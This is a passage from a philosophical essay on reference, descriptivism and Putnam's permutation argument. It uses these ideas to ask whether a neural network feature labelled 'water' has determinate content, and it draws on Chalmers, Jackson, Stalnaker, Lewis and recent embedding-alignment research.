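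Soames answers that one clear case is enough to refute a proposed description, so the success of Kripke's examples doesn't show that speakers can judge every case. Some cases are unclear, as when Mary sees Smith in the distance, mistakes him for Jones, and says, "Jones is raking leaves." Soames thinks we can plausibly take her to refer to both men, because she intends to talk about Jones and also about the man she sees. Competent speakers may disagree about cases like this, even where the name does refer to someone.

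Block and Stalnaker doubt that speakers' verdicts come from understanding the word alone. In a passage that Chalmers and Jackson quote, they write that such reasoning also draws on "implicit and explicit theories and general methodological principles" that people absorb from their scientific culture. In one real case they give, jade turned out to be two different substances, and people decided there were two sorts of jade. In another, rheumatism turned out to involve several diseases behind one syndrome, and people came to use the word for the syndrome. Block and Stalnaker think that considerations such as simplicity guide such decisions, and that we can't always work out in advance what to say just from knowing the language. Chalmers and Jackson reply that this background knowledge may cause our verdicts without being needed to justify them.

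This disagreement is about what speakers can work out, and the existence of a primary intension can't settle it. A theory of reference by description is more than trivial only if speakers have some grasp of the description and the term refers to what it does because of that grasp.

### Circular descriptions

Some descriptions have a different fault, in that they already rely on the reference they are meant to fix. If a man in a restaurant orders "whatever she's having" and she has ordered the soup, the waiter can bring him soup. But if she has ordered "whatever he's having", the waiter can't bring either of them anything.

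In Soames's example, someone knows only that Cicero was the Roman orator who denounced Catiline, and that Catiline was the senator whom Cicero denounced. Either description could identify someone if something else fixed what the other name refers to. Together they amount only to the claim that some Roman orator denounced some Roman senator, which doesn't single out anyone. This person can still use the names to refer to Cicero and Catiline, so something other than the descriptions must fix what the names refer to.

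Soames finds the same fault in Lewis's "the place I have heard of under the name 'Toromeo'". To hear of a place under that name, I must hear people use the name to refer to it. The description picks out the right place only because the name already refers to it through some other process. As with the order for soup, one speaker can borrow reference this way, but the borrowing can't explain how the name refers to anything in the first place.

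"The causal source of this token" avoids this circle because we can explain causation without mentioning reference. But every use of a name has many causal sources, including the speaker's vocal cords, the person from whom the speaker learned the name, and the place itself. A causal descriptivist has to specify the right kind of source, which is why Lewis needed the causal theorists. Once the description includes their theory, it is no longer vague, but the triviality objection applies again.

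Circularity and triviality therefore need different replies. A circular description can't be what first fixes a term's reference, even if every speaker associates it with the term. A non-circular description could, but we need evidence that it does. Circularity is hard to avoid across a whole language, because most descriptions people give contain other names and kind terms. Soames calls the idea that our whole network of names and kind terms has a descriptive foundation "an unsupported article of faith". Fixing the reference of all the terms together might avoid the need for a starting point, but Putnam argued that structure alone leaves far too many ways to assign references.

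Chalmers and Jackson accept a related restriction. They claim that someone who has the concept of water and enough information about the world can work out what water is. This claim would be trivial if the information could include statements about water, so they exclude from it the word "water" and near-synonyms such as "aqueous".

### Labels that are always available

A researcher who wants a label for W that can't be wrong can write "whatever W represents". As long as W represents something definite, this label is correct on every theory of content. But it is circular, because we would have to know what W represents to tell what the label describes. A scoring model given only this label could do no better than chance at predicting which passages activate W.

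The label "whatever property normally causes W" can also be given to any feature that has a normal cause. It isn't circular, because it doesn't mention representation. It also suggests a way to investigate W, just as "whoever left these fingerprints" gives a detective a lead without identifying a suspect. But a scoring model given this label would do no better than chance until researchers found the cause and added it to the label.

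However, the causal label can be wrong about W's content, just as "burnt toast" can be wrong about what the kitchen smoke alarm signals. If normal causes don't determine W's content, "whatever property normally causes W" describes a cause of W and not what W represents. If they do, the label is correct, but W would have the same content even if nobody had written the label.

An ordinary label such as "water" is much more informative than either of these, since it predicts which passages activate W. But it can be wrong, like the labels in the swapped spreadsheet rows, so it can't fix W's content.

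A description inside the network would be a better candidate than a researcher's label for fixing what W represents. Suppose earlier features for "clear", "drinkable" and "liquid" jointly activate W, and removing the "drinkable" feature makes W also respond to paint thinner. The network would then contain something like a description that helps to control W. This would be evidence about how W works, and the triviality objection wouldn't apply, because not every feature has to work this way. But we would still have to ask what makes the earlier features represent clearness, drinkability and liquids. As Stalnaker notes, Lewis himself emphasised that defining one term using others only passes the problem on to those others.

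In the first test case, where the evidence doesn't rule out any of three rival labels for W, the always-available labels don't help. Each rival has its own primary intension, and we can't determine from the framework which one belongs to W. The label "whatever property normally causes W" doesn't identify one either, because W's causes include something that fits each rival. We also can't infer from the fact that some description is bound to match W's content that this content is determinate. That argument assumes there is a determinate content to match, which is what we wanted to find out.

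For the Twin Earth case, we can draw a matrix for W like the one for "water". If W represents H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, the top row contains H₂O twice and the bottom row contains XYZ twice. If W instead represents the clear, drinkable liquid in rivers and lakes on both planets, each row contains H₂O followed by XYZ. Both matrices have the same diagonal, H₂O followed by XYZ, so if we knew only W's primary intension at these two worlds, we wouldn't know whether W has the same content on both planets.

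The causal label seems to distinguish the planets, since W's causes lead back to a different liquid on each. But researchers on both planets could write the label in the same words. The difference comes from the two liquids and their effects on the writers, so it would remain if the researchers deleted the label.

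## How do Chalmers and Jackson answer, and does the answer carry over to features?

Chalmers and Jackson base their argument on speakers' ability to work out what "water" applies to from a description that doesn't contain the word. The triviality objection doesn't rule out this ability, because a matching description could exist even if speakers lacked it.

If speakers have this ability, their words follow a pattern they grasp, even if they can't state it. W might follow such a pattern too, but somebody or something would have to work it out.

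### From a description to a verdict

An application conditional has the form "if E, then C". E describes a way the world might be without using a certain term, and C is a claim about what that term applies to. For "water", E might describe a clear liquid that falls as rain, fills the lakes and consists of XYZ, and C would be "water is XYZ". The conditional is a priori if someone who understands it can know it without further evidence from experience. It can be a priori even if C is false, because it states only what follows if E is true. It is also compatible with Kripke's view that water could not have been anything but H₂O, because E describes a way our own world might turn out to be.

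Some conditionals of this kind aren't a priori. "If the glass contains H₂O, it contains water" is one, since a person can understand it without knowing any chemistry. Chalmers and Jackson add the missing facts to the first half. Once E also specifies which molecules make up the liquid in the lakes, and how that liquid looks and behaves, a person who understands "water" can conclude that the glass contains water. They argue that E can include anything else the person would need to learn from experience.

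To keep the method from being trivial, E must contain nontrivially sufficient information, meaning information that settles what a term applies to without using the term or a close relative of it. Chalmers and Jackson don't define this notion exactly. They also accept that there may be no such information for a few basic concepts, perhaps including time, space, cause and consciousness. For example, we may be unable to settle the facts about time without mentioning time.

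For ordinary truths about nature, they propose one enormous description with four parts:

- P: all the truths of microphysics, including the laws
- Q: all the truths about what conscious experiences are like
- T: a statement that the world contains nothing beyond what P and Q require
- I: a "you are here" marker that identifies the thinker and the present time

Without Q, the description might not settle what is red or hot, since those words seem to depend on how things look and feel. Without T, it would leave open whether there are also angels. Without I, a thinker in a universe that contained both Earth and Twin Earth couldn't tell which planet was home, or whether "water" applied to H₂O or XYZ. The claim is that for any ordinary truth M about nature, such as "water covers much of this planet", the conditional

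(P and Q and T and I) → M

is a priori.

No human could read such a description, so Chalmers and Jackson imagine a person with a "virtual world" machine. It stores the physics, calculates how matter behaves on a larger scale, and reproduces any experience in Q. The person sets aside every other belief about the world, then uses the machine to find a lake, see how the liquid looks, and check what that liquid and the liquids elsewhere are made of. The person would seem to need no further facts to say whether the lake contained water.

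### Judging without a definition

Block and Stalnaker argued that "water" has no satisfactory definition. Chalmers and Jackson largely agree, but deny that an a priori conditional needs one. Their evidence is Edmund Gettier's argument that knowledge is not just justified true belief. Suppose Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. Smith has no idea where Brown is, but validly infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified and true, yet Smith doesn't seem to know it.

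Readers reach this verdict by thinking about the story, which never mentions knowledge, and they do so without a definition of knowledge, since four decades of attempts had produced none that was widely accepted. Philosophers usually reject a proposed definition because it conflicts with their verdict on some case, so the verdicts come first. Although readers may be applying a simpler rule, such as that a belief inferred only from a falsehood isn't knowledge, philosophers test such rules against cases too, and a complete list of them would amount to the missing definition.

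If the lack of a definition ruled out a priori conditionals for "water", it would also rule them out for "knowledge", where we have good reason to accept them. This is an effective answer to the argument from missing definitions, but it doesn't show that "water" works like "knowledge". The case for that depends on examples like the virtual world machine.

Block and Stalnaker also attacked definitions such as "the unique waterish stuff around here", using cases where several substances fit. Suppose two liquids with the same look and taste filled the lakes and oceans in roughly equal amounts. Chalmers and Jackson think we would say there were two sorts of water, so "unique" doesn't belong in the definition. But we learn this by judging a described case, which is the ability they are defending. If one liquid were dominant and the other existed only in small pockets, we might call only the dominant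 one "water". Each new case may require another clause, and they see no need for a complete definition.

Their view is therefore less descriptivist than it first appears. A word's primary intension is a pattern of verdicts, and there may be no description of manageable length that produces the same pattern. Jackson is somewhat more optimistic than Chalmers about finding one. So if an explainer fails to find an accurate short label for W, that wouldn't show that W's content is indefinite.

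### One name, two users

People can use the same name with different application conditionals. In Chalmers and Jackson's example, the astronomer Leverrier uses "Neptune" for whatever planet disturbs the orbit of Uranus. He needs no further evidence to know that Neptune, if it exists, disturbs Uranus. His wife picks up the name knowing only that it belongs to something in the sky that her husband is looking for. She could also work out what "Neptune" applies to, but she would need information about what her husband means by it.

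We can see the difference in a scenario where a planet disturbs Uranus but Leverrier has given the name "Neptune" to a comet. If they suppose that this scenario is actual, his wife should conclude that Neptune is the comet, while Leverrier, going by how he really uses the name, should conclude that it is the planet. Chalmers and Jackson therefore treat a priori knowledge as relative to a speaker, at least for names. They think "water" might vary in the same way between a city dweller who knows water only as the liquid from taps and a beach dweller who knows it only as the liquid in the ocean.

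Stalnaker thinks this variation leads to a peculiar account of communication. If the primary intension is what speakers grasp, then what you come to believe when you accept my statement is rarely what I believed when I made it. Defenders can reply that we still share the secondary intension, since Leverrier and his wife are talking about the same planet. But Stalnaker objects that, on this theory, speakers have only indirect access to this shared content.

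The variation also affects labels. Two researchers who both write "water" beside W may associate different conditionals with the word, and a spreadsheet of labels wouldn't show the difference.

### Verdicts from the armchair

If Block and Stalnaker are right that people rely on background theories when they judge scenarios, those judgments aren't a priori, even if people can make them without further investigation. For example, someone who has learned that nature contains many distinct substances may be more willing to use "water" for only one of them.

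Chalmers and Jackson answer with a dilemma that applies to any background belief, such as the belief that the world is fairly simple. People can still judge what their words apply to in a scenario whose description implies that the world isn't simple. If the background belief influences those judgements, it can't justify them, because it is false in that scenario. Anyone who discovered that the scenario was actual would give up the belief and still have reason to keep the judgements. The belief would only help to explain how people came to have a concept that works this way. If the belief doesn't influence those judgements, it matters only in scenarios whose descriptions already imply that the world is simple, and there people can get the belief from the description.

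The answer works well for beliefs about the world, since a full description will confirm or contradict them. It works less well for methods, such as classifying liquids by what they are made of rather than how they behave, because a description of the world doesn't determine which method to adopt. Chalmers and Jackson can treat the method as part of a person's concept of water, so that someone with a different method has a different concept. Block and Stalnaker can say instead that the two people share a concept but weigh the evidence differently.

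"Rheumatism" shows how hard it can be to decide between these accounts. Chalmers and Jackson suggest that the word may originally have been indeterminate between a syndrome and the most common disease causing it. Applying the word to the syndrome would then have refined the concept, and applying it to the disease would have been equally rational. They regard such cases as exceptions.

Ball, in *Two-Dimensionalism and the Social Character of Meaning*, imagines a thinker who is willing in principle to revise any belief in response to evidence, especially expert testimony. Nothing would be a priori for this thinker, but they could still find "Hesperus is Phosphorus" informative and "Hesperus is Hesperus" trivial. If such a thinker is possible, the difference between the two sentences can't generally be that only one is a priori. Chalmers (2004), in *The Foundations of Two-Dimensional Semantics*,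 mentions that people who doubt that anything is a priori could instead ask what it would be rational to conclude on the supposition that a description is true. That may be enough for a theory of what words apply to, which mainly needs a stable pattern of verdicts, though a defence of a priori knowledge needs more.

### Our word, or the word they would use?

We can read the question of what "water" applies to when Twin Earth is taken as actual in two ways. On the contextual reading, we ask what the word refers to when someone on Twin Earth uses it. On the epistemic reading, we ask what we should conclude about water, using our own word, if our planet turns out to be like Twin Earth.

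Chalmers rejects the contextual reading because its results depend on what counts as the same word. If the same spelling is enough, there is a possible world where "bachelors are unmarried" means that horses are cows. The sentence is false there, and every other sentence is false in some world for the same reason. If only uses of the English word count, Twin Earth's "water" is arguably a different word. "Water is H₂O" would then be true wherever anyone used it, although chemists had to discover it. We could count words with the same descriptive meaning, but that assumes the kind of meaning that a primary intension is supposed to explain.

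Sentences about language raise a further problem, because a sentence can be true in every context of use without being a priori. "Someone has produced a sentence" is true whenever anyone says it, but we know it only from experience.

The epistemic reading avoids these problems by giving no special role to words that people use within the scenario. For a sentence S and a scenario W*, it states:

S's primary intension is true at W* if and only if "if D, then S" is a priori

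where D is a complete description of W*. If the people in W* use "water" for steel, this has no effect on what our word applies to there. If W* contains no language at all, "someone has produced a sentence" is simply false there. Chalmers accepts that Stalnaker's contextual approach is useful for cases of misunderstanding, such as the driver's remark about contacts. The two approaches can both be legitimate, because they answer different questions.

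The definition itself would be trivial if a complete description had to include "water is H₂O" or its denial, because we could then simply read the verdict off the description. Chalmers replies that we can remove most words from the description without losing information. We can replace "water" with facts about appearance, behaviour, composition and location, and "Hesperus" with similar facts. For "Gödel", we may need facts about how people have used the name, but we can state those without using the name to refer to anyone. Once we have removed as many words as we can, only a small fraction of our vocabulary should remain.

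### Is there a neutral language?

The remaining vocabulary must also be neutral between the two ways of considering a scenario. When we consider Twin Earth as counterfactual, water there is still H₂O. If we included that claim in the description, we couldn't conclude that water is XYZ when we consider Twin Earth as actual. Chalmers therefore allows only semantically neutral words, which work the same either way, plus "I" and "now" to mark the thinker's position. "Philosopher", "friend" and "cause" are plausibly neutral, while "water" and "Hesperus" are not.

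Neutrality is difficult to define, and Chalmers relies on an intuitive grasp of it, leaving a formal definition to future research. One possible definition counts a word as neutral if exact duplicates of its speaker would always mean the same thing by it. This correctly excludes "water", but it wrongly includes a word that a speaker introduces to stand rigidly for their own height. Duplicates are equally tall, so they would mean the same thing by the word, yet what it stands for in counterfactual worlds depends on the speaker's actual height.

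Stalnaker doubts that a completely neutral language is possible. The content of its words would have to come from the speaker's internal properties alone, and he doubts that any account of how this happens can succeed. We can only describe the world using the things, properties and relations that we find in it. But Stalnaker allows that people can usually find a description neutral on whatever they disagree about. For instance, two people who disagree about what water is can both talk about "the liquid in the lakes".

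This local neutrality is enough to show that speakers have a real ability to apply "water", but not to give a complete theory of reference, because it takes for granted what "liquid" and "lake" refer to. Stalnaker adds that the epistemic reading treats a priori knowledge as a starting point, so it doesn't directly address which facts give words their intensions. Raatikainen, in *Chalmers and Semantics*, also finds the reasoning circular in places and concludes that it is unclear whether the theory can achieve everything claimed for it.

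These gaps are easier to overlook for "water" than for a feature, because with "water" we already have a thinker who understands the word.

### Referring without reflecting

*Reference and Response* (deRosset 2010) describes a useful intermediate case. Ethan, a three-year-old, hears a children's story in which Peter tells people about Jesus. He then uses the name to tell his friends about Peter, and he can answer simple questions, such as whether Peter was a woman. We would naturally say that he is talking about the apostle. But the story would fit almost any Christian evangelist, so Ethan doesn't know enough about Peter to single him out.

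An adult in this position could rely on other people, thinking of Peter as "the man my teachers were talking about", but Ethan can't. deRosset cites evidence that typical three-year-olds don't reliably distinguish a word from what it stands for, and that they fail tests of understanding other people's false beliefs. If someone gave Ethan a full description of the world and asked him who Peter was, he would stare rather than answer.

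deRosset quotes an unpublished reply by Chalmers, which is that Ethan's actual performance doesn't matter. What counts is whether ideal reasoning with Ethan's concepts would support the right conclusion. deRosset answers that we normally find out what concepts people have from how they are disposed to judge cases. Ethan's dispositions suggest something like "an important man who told a lot of people about Jesus", which doesn't single out the apostle. Even if Chalmers is right, deRosset argues, nothing in Ethan's psychology need single him out. A causal theory has a simpler explanation, which is that Ethan got the name from people who were already using it for the apostle.

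The example suggests that a speaker can refer to something without being able to evaluate application conditionals. So W's inability to reflect doesn't prove that it lacks content, but it does mean that we can't explain any content it has by appealing to W's own judgements.

### W's activity is not a verdict

W's being active or inactive is not even a simple kind of judgement that something is or isn't water, because W's activity doesn't distinguish between accepting that something is water, denying it and wondering about it. For example, W may well be strongly active on a denial such as "The lakes here contain no water, only something that looks like it." Researchers could write descriptions of Earth and Twin Earth without the word "water", run them through the model and record W's activity on each, but this would only add to the evidence about which texts activate W.

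We could try to do without a judge by using the contextual reading and asking what W would have represented if its network had come from other surroundings. To answer that, we would already need to know what makes W represent anything. The epistemic reading needs a thinker, which could be either the language model as a whole or a person who interprets the network.

### An interpreter with all the facts

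Suppose an ideal interpreter receives a complete account of W's network, including its weights, training, the texts it learned from, and the writers of those texts and their surroundings. To keep the information nontrivial, the account can't include what W represents, or use "means" or "is about" for any state of the network. If the universe contains both Earth and Twin Earth, the account also needs a marker showing which planet the network comes from. The interpreter then judges whether W represents water.

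Chalmers and Jackson don't claim to have shown that such a judgement is possible. Their argument is about truths about nature, outside the psychological, social and evaluative domains, and "W represents water" is at least close to a psychological claim. They think their full description also determines what people believe and intend, but they leave this out of the argument.

Even if the interpreter can reach a verdict, it only shows how the interpreter's concept of representation, expressed by the word "represents", applies to the network. It doesn't give W its content, just as a reader's verdict on the Gettier story doesn't cause Smith to lack knowledge. An interpreter who thinks that states represent their normal causes will base the verdict on those causes, while one who thinks that only a state's present role matters will base it on that role. Leverrier could settle what he meant by "Neptune"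 because he had introduced the name, but no interpreter has that authority over W.

In the first test case, the interpreter knows everything about the network, including how W responds to passages about muddy rivers and gin. The ordinary concept of representation may not determine whether W's activity on gin is a mistake. If something in W's history does determine this, the interpreter can report it. Otherwise, choosing "water" over "clear drinkable liquid" would be like choosing the syndrome over the disease for "rheumatism". The choice might be sensible, and other researchers might adopt it, but it would refine how we talk about W without discovering what W had represented all along.

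In the Twin Earth case, the interpreter can do better than any test on the networks, because the account includes the two liquids. If the interpreter's concept of representation covers distant causes, the interpreter will judge that W represents H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. If it covers only what happens inside a network, the interpreter will reach the same verdict for both planets.

### What the model would call "water"

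A language model, unlike W, can answer questions. Researchers could describe many liquids to it without using "water" or a synonym, and ask whether each one is water. Suppose the model says yes to a muddy or salty liquid made of the same stuff as the liquid in the lakes, and no to a clear, drinkable liquid made of something else. The pattern of its answers would then be much like a primary intension, and would fit "water" better than "clear drinkable liquid".

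The researchers would have to rule out the possibility that a model is merely repeating conclusions from discussions of Putnam's example, since current models were probably trained on those discussions. The networks in our Twin Earth case can't do this because their training texts predate the rise of chemistry, but researchers working with real models would need unfamiliar scenarios.

The answers may also change with the wording of the question, so the researchers would have to decide which answers were mistakes. We can imagine a person answering with more time, a better memory and clearer thinking. It is less obvious what it would mean for a model to reason better while keeping the same concept, because further training might improve its reasoning and also change its concept. The disagreement over Ethan arises again here. The model's actual answers may be too irregular to match any one label,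 but if we use idealised answers instead, we need some reason to think that the idealisation preserves what the model means.

At best, the answers would show what the model's word "water" applies to, and W is only one of many features that may be active while the model answers. Researchers could remove W and repeat the questions. If the model then began to call gin water, W would evidently have helped it tell the two apart. But W could help with that judgement without representing water. Similarly, a cook who loses the sense of smell may no longer notice when milk has gone off, but the receptors in the cook's nose respond to certain molecules and need not represent spoiled milk.

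In the first test case, too, the right account of the word can differ from the right label for the feature. The model might consistently deny that gin is water while W remains active on some passages about gin. W may represent water, with other features correcting its mistakes, or it may represent a broader class of liquids, which other features narrow down. The model's answers fit both explanations, so they can make "water" the right account of the word without making it the right label for W.

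Researchers could measure W at the moment the model gives its answer, in many scenarios and several languages. If W were active whenever the model judged that a liquid was water and inactive whenever it judged otherwise, this would be much better evidence for the label than activity on passages that mention water, because it would connect W to the model's judgments and not just to the text it processes. W might still represent something else, such as the model's readiness to say "yes", which the researchers could test by also asking whether each liquid was something other than water.

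In the Twin Earth case, the two identical models give identical answers. Suppose both apply "water" to whatever has the same hidden makeup as the liquid in the lakes around here. This pattern picks out H₂O when "here" is Earth and XYZ when "here" is Twin Earth. A human speaker is on one planet or the other, so the "you are here" marker determines which liquid the word picks out. But for a model, "here" could mean where the computer is or where the writers of its training texts lived.

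Suppose engineers copy the Earth network onto a computer on Twin Earth. The copy's word "water" applies to XYZ if "here" means the computer's location, but it still applies to H₂O if "here" means the writers' home. The model's dispositions can't determine which reading is right, because they are the same on both computers.

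## Could all the labels together fix content by their structure?

A description can fix what a term refers to only if the description's own words already refer to something. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) gives the example of a detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain crimes. The name gets its reference from words the detective could already use. The detective could also introduce two names together, "Jack the Ripper" and "Jill the Slasher", for a couple who each committed some of the crimes and are related in a certain way. Neither name then has to refer to someone before the other does.

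Global descriptivism extends this method to the whole vocabulary. On this view, every term refers to whatever plays, or comes closest to playing, its part in the whole theory, so no term's reference has to be fixed before the others'. If this worked for a network, W and the features for "clear", "drinkable" and "liquid" could help to fix one another's content.

### Taking out the names

Global descriptivists use a method that Frank Ramsey proposed for the theoretical terms of science. They replace every term in the theory with a variable, except for logical words such as "and" and "not", and then claim that there are things, properties and relations that make the result true (Stalnaker 2004, *Lewis on Intentionality*). This claim is the theory's Ramsey sentence.

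Take W and two other features, R, which researchers label "river", and T, which they label "thirst". Suppose W tends to be active in the same passages as R and in the same passages as T, but R and T are rarely active together. If A stands for "tends to be active with", the pattern is

A(W, R), A(W, T), not A(R, T)

and its Ramsey sentence is

There are w, r, t and a relation X such that X(w, r), X(w, t) and not X(r, t)

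On this proposal, W represents whatever takes the place of *w*. We would like *w* to be water, *r* to be rivers, *t* to be thirst, and X to be the relation of tending to occur together. Water occurs in rivers, and thirsty people look for water, but most thirst occurs far from any river.

W is related in the same way to R and T, so we could swap rivers and thirst and the sentence would still be true. More features would remove this symmetry. For instance, R might often be active with a feature for bridges, while T is not. But a more serious problem remains however many features we add.

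### Gin, violins and Tuesdays

An interpretation *I* assigns a thing I(n) to each name *n*, and a set of pairs I(A) to the relation A. Let π be a permutation, which exchanges the things in the world one for one and leaves none out. We can use it to define a second interpretation, *J*:

J(n) = π(I(n))

J(A) = all the pairs (π(x), π(y)) such that (x, y) is in I(A)

For any two names *m* and *n*, the following are then equivalent:

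- A(m, n) is true under J
- (π(I(m)), π(I(n))) is in J(A)
- (I(m), I(n)) is in I(A)
- A(m, n) is true under I

The middle two are equivalent because π never sends two things to the same place. Adding "not", "and", "every" or "some" preserves the equivalence, since π also maps something to every object. So every sentence of the theory has the same truth value under both interpretations, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

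For our three features, let π exchange water with gin, rivers with violins, and thirst with Tuesdays:

| | Intended interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| W | Water | Gin |
| R | Rivers | Violins |
| T | Thirst | Tuesdays |
| X holds between two things if | they tend to occur together | the things exchanged for them tend to occur together |

Under the permuted interpretation, X holds between gin and violins because water and rivers tend to occur together. It also holds between gin and Tuesdays, but not between violins and Tuesdays. The Ramsey sentence is true, and W represents gin.

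PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, a bibliography edited by Tim Button, describes a version of the same argument in which the word "cat" could turn out to apply to cherries. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, makes a similar argument about an ideal theory, which is consistent and elegant and seems to predict every observation correctly. If the world contains enough things, we can match them one for one with the things in a model of the theory and carry the model's relations over to them. The theory is then true of the world on that interpretation. Unless something singles out a different interpretation as the intended one, an ideal theory can't be false. Putnam therefore rejected the strong form of realism that says an ideal theory could be false. Lewis finds this conclusion incredible. He instead blames global descriptivism, which he thinks can't be the whole truth about reference.

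The mathematician Max Newman had raised much the same objection half a century earlier. Bertrand Russell had claimed that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. In Newman's (1928) *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. For example, a group of people has the same structure as a diagram with a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances. Newman pointed out that any collection with the right number of members can have any structure, because whichever pairs we choose, some relation holds between exactly those pairs. If we know only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we know nothing about the world except how many things it contains.

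In a world of only 1,000 things, there would be 997,002,000 ways to assign three different things to W, R and T. For each assignment, some relation makes the Ramsey sentence true.

Russell could reply that an arbitrary list of pairs isn't a real relation. Newman answered with an example of four objects named *a*, α, β and γ. Suppose we want a relation that links *a* to each of the other three but doesn't link those three to one another. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is such a relation, and it isn't just a list of pairs. Newman argued that we can't dismiss it as trivial and insist on an important relation, because if we know only which things the relations hold between, we have no way to compare their importance.

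Structure does narrow the possible interpretations once we specify the relation, but specifying it relies on more than structure. If X has to be the relation of tending to occur together, for example, gin and violins no longer fit.

### Is a causal condition just more theory?

We could try to exclude gin by adding that each term must have a causal link to what it refers to. Putnam replies that explaining how "causes" refers is as hard as explaining how "cat" does. Suppose we add the sentence "water causes activity in W" to our theory. The permutation also reinterprets "causes", so that gin "causes" whatever water really causes, and the new sentence is still true under the permuted interpretation. Putnam's opponents call this the "just more theory" response, because it treats any proposed constraint on reference as another sentence to interpret.

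Lewis answers that the interpretation has to satisfy the causal condition itself, not just make the sentence stating it true. Bread won't bake in a cold oven, even if we reinterpret "hot" so that "the oven is hot" is true. If water causes W's activity and gin does not, the permuted interpretation violates the condition, however we reinterpret "causes".

A sceptic can still ask how the words in Lewis's answer get their reference, and can ask the same about every further answer. Lewis accepts that the sceptic's opponent can't win under the rules of debate, but adds that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". The answer may still be correct, and its words may refer because of the constraint they describe. Stalnaker finds this wholly persuasive. He points out that the constraint is part of a theorist's account of how speakers are related to the world, and the speakers themselves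 needn't believe it. The dispute has continued. PhilPapers lists several philosophers who think Putnam's response begs the question, but Button has defended it.

Lewis's answer is especially convincing for W, because nobody supposes that the network contains a theory of its own reference. If W has the right connection to water, it has that connection whether or not anyone states it. But Lewis is confident that some constraint exists because he finds it obvious that our words have fairly definite reference. We can't draw the same inference for W, because it isn't obvious that W has definite content.

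### Natural properties

Lewis is a causal descriptivist, so he prefers to put causal conditions inside the descriptions and look elsewhere for his constraint. He proposes that some things and classes are better suited than others to be referents, because their boundaries follow real similarities and differences in nature. The class of silver things is better than the class of metal things, and the class of green things is worse still. "Grue" things, which are green if someone examines them before a certain date and otherwise blue, are even worse. The correct interpretation is the one that best balances the naturalness of the referents against the truth of the theory.

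Naturalness is close to the idea of "important" relations, which Newman rejected because he thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic quality of what the world contains. Lewis replies to critics of naturalness that physics already tries to discover which properties are fundamental, so anyone who takes physics at face value should accept some distinction between fundamental properties and the rest.

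Naturalness counts against the permuted interpretation, whose relation is highly artificial. But with only three features, a wrong interpretation can also be natural. France borders both Spain and Germany, which don't border each other, so W could represent France, R Spain and T Germany. Stalnaker makes the same point about a theory that consists only of "all swans are black". Its Ramsey sentence is true if there are any two properties such that everything with the first also has the second.

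A theory with millions of terms should be much harder to fit by accident. But Newman observed that anyone who restricts the relations to a favoured class still has to show that those relations can't also generate the unwanted structures. Lewis himself expects some indeterminacy to remain. He doubts, for instance, that rabbits are much more natural than undetached parts of rabbits.

We also have to decide which terms to interpret. Stalnaker points out that naturalness constrains the interpretation of predicates, so it is unclear how to apply it to a person's behaviour. This is awkward for Lewis, who would rather explain thought before language. For networks, an autoencoder provides a list of features to treat as predicates, but autoencoders of different sizes provide different lists. A network that uses three colours and three shapes has one Ramsey sentence if we start from six features, one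 for each colour and shape, and another if we start from nine, one for each combination. We would need some other reason to choose a list before we could ask which contents fit it best.

### Holism and indirectness

Stalnaker thinks global descriptivism has unacceptable consequences even if naturalness rules out most wrong interpretations. Since the whole theory defines each term, a change anywhere in it changes what every term means. By contrast, if a mapmaker swaps two neighbouring suburbs by mistake, the map is wrong about those suburbs but still represents the rest of the city as before. But under global descriptivism, people who changed one belief would change the content of nearly all their beliefs, even if they kept using the same sentences. Similarly, a training step in a network that slightly altered when R is active would change the description that defines W.

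Descriptivists can reply that the referent usually stays the same when the description changes a little. W would still represent water as long as water remained the best fit. Stalnaker objects that this stability depends on the surrounding world, and asks why anyone would then work so hard to explain content by internal facts. His objection is a fair challenge to Lewis's larger project, but the descriptivist reply is good enough for labels. A researcher who writes "water" wants to know what W picks out, and a small change in an unwritten definition needn't make the label wrong.

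Stalnaker also objects that global descriptivism makes all our thought too indirect. His model is Evans's name "Julius", which refers by stipulation to whoever invented the zip. Someone who accepts "Julius was born in Minsk" believes that the inventor of the zip was born in Minsk, but has no idea who that is. Stalnaker argues that if global descriptivism were true, we would be in this position with everything, and so "we never know what we are talking about". We could think of water only as whatever plays the water role. Learning that it is H₂O wouldn't help, because we would know hydrogen and oxygen in the same indirect way.

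We would be worse off than Evans was with "Julius", because he already understood "invented" and "zip", whereas a Ramsey sentence contains only variables and logical words.

This is a strong objection to a theory of human thought, since people see, touch and drink water. It is weaker against a similar theory of a language model that has learned only from text. Perhaps the model's access to water is that indirect, and W represents only whatever plays a certain role. In that case, the label "water" is more specific than W's content.

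### Do different models share a structure?

Different networks seem to share some structure. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that models become more alike as they grow and improve because they all approximate the same underlying reality. They gave the same inputs to different models and checked whether inputs represented similarly in one model were also represented similarly in another. The agreement increased with the models' size and ability, even when the models worked with different kinds of data.

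Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, matched two embedding models without giving them any inputs in common. They took the lists of numbers that one model produced for a million passages and the other produced for a million different passages. They then trained a translator, vec2vec, to convert either model's lists into a shared space and from there into the other model's lists.

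The researchers had no correct translations to train on, so they used four indirect tests. A second network should be unable to tell translated lists from real ones. A list should be unchanged after going into the shared space and back, and after going to the other model's space and back. The similarities between translated lists should match those in the target space. When the researchers left out single parts of this training, the method stopped working.

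Jha and colleagues measured success by translating the list for a passage and finding the closest match among 8,192 real lists from the other model. Across every pairing of five text models, the closest match belonged to the right passage 82–100% of the time, whereas a guess would be right about once in 8,000. Success rates were much lower for some medical records, falling to 1% for the hardest pairs of models, and ranged from 0 to 72% for translations to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligns the spaces with simpler, linear transformations.

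These results are consistent with the permutation argument. Jha and colleagues compared lists by the same fixed mathematical measure of similarity in both spaces, so they couldn't invent a new relation for the second model, as we did for gin and violins. Newman accepted that structure is informative when we specify the relation, and vec2vec shows that it can be very informative.

### Matching two models to each other

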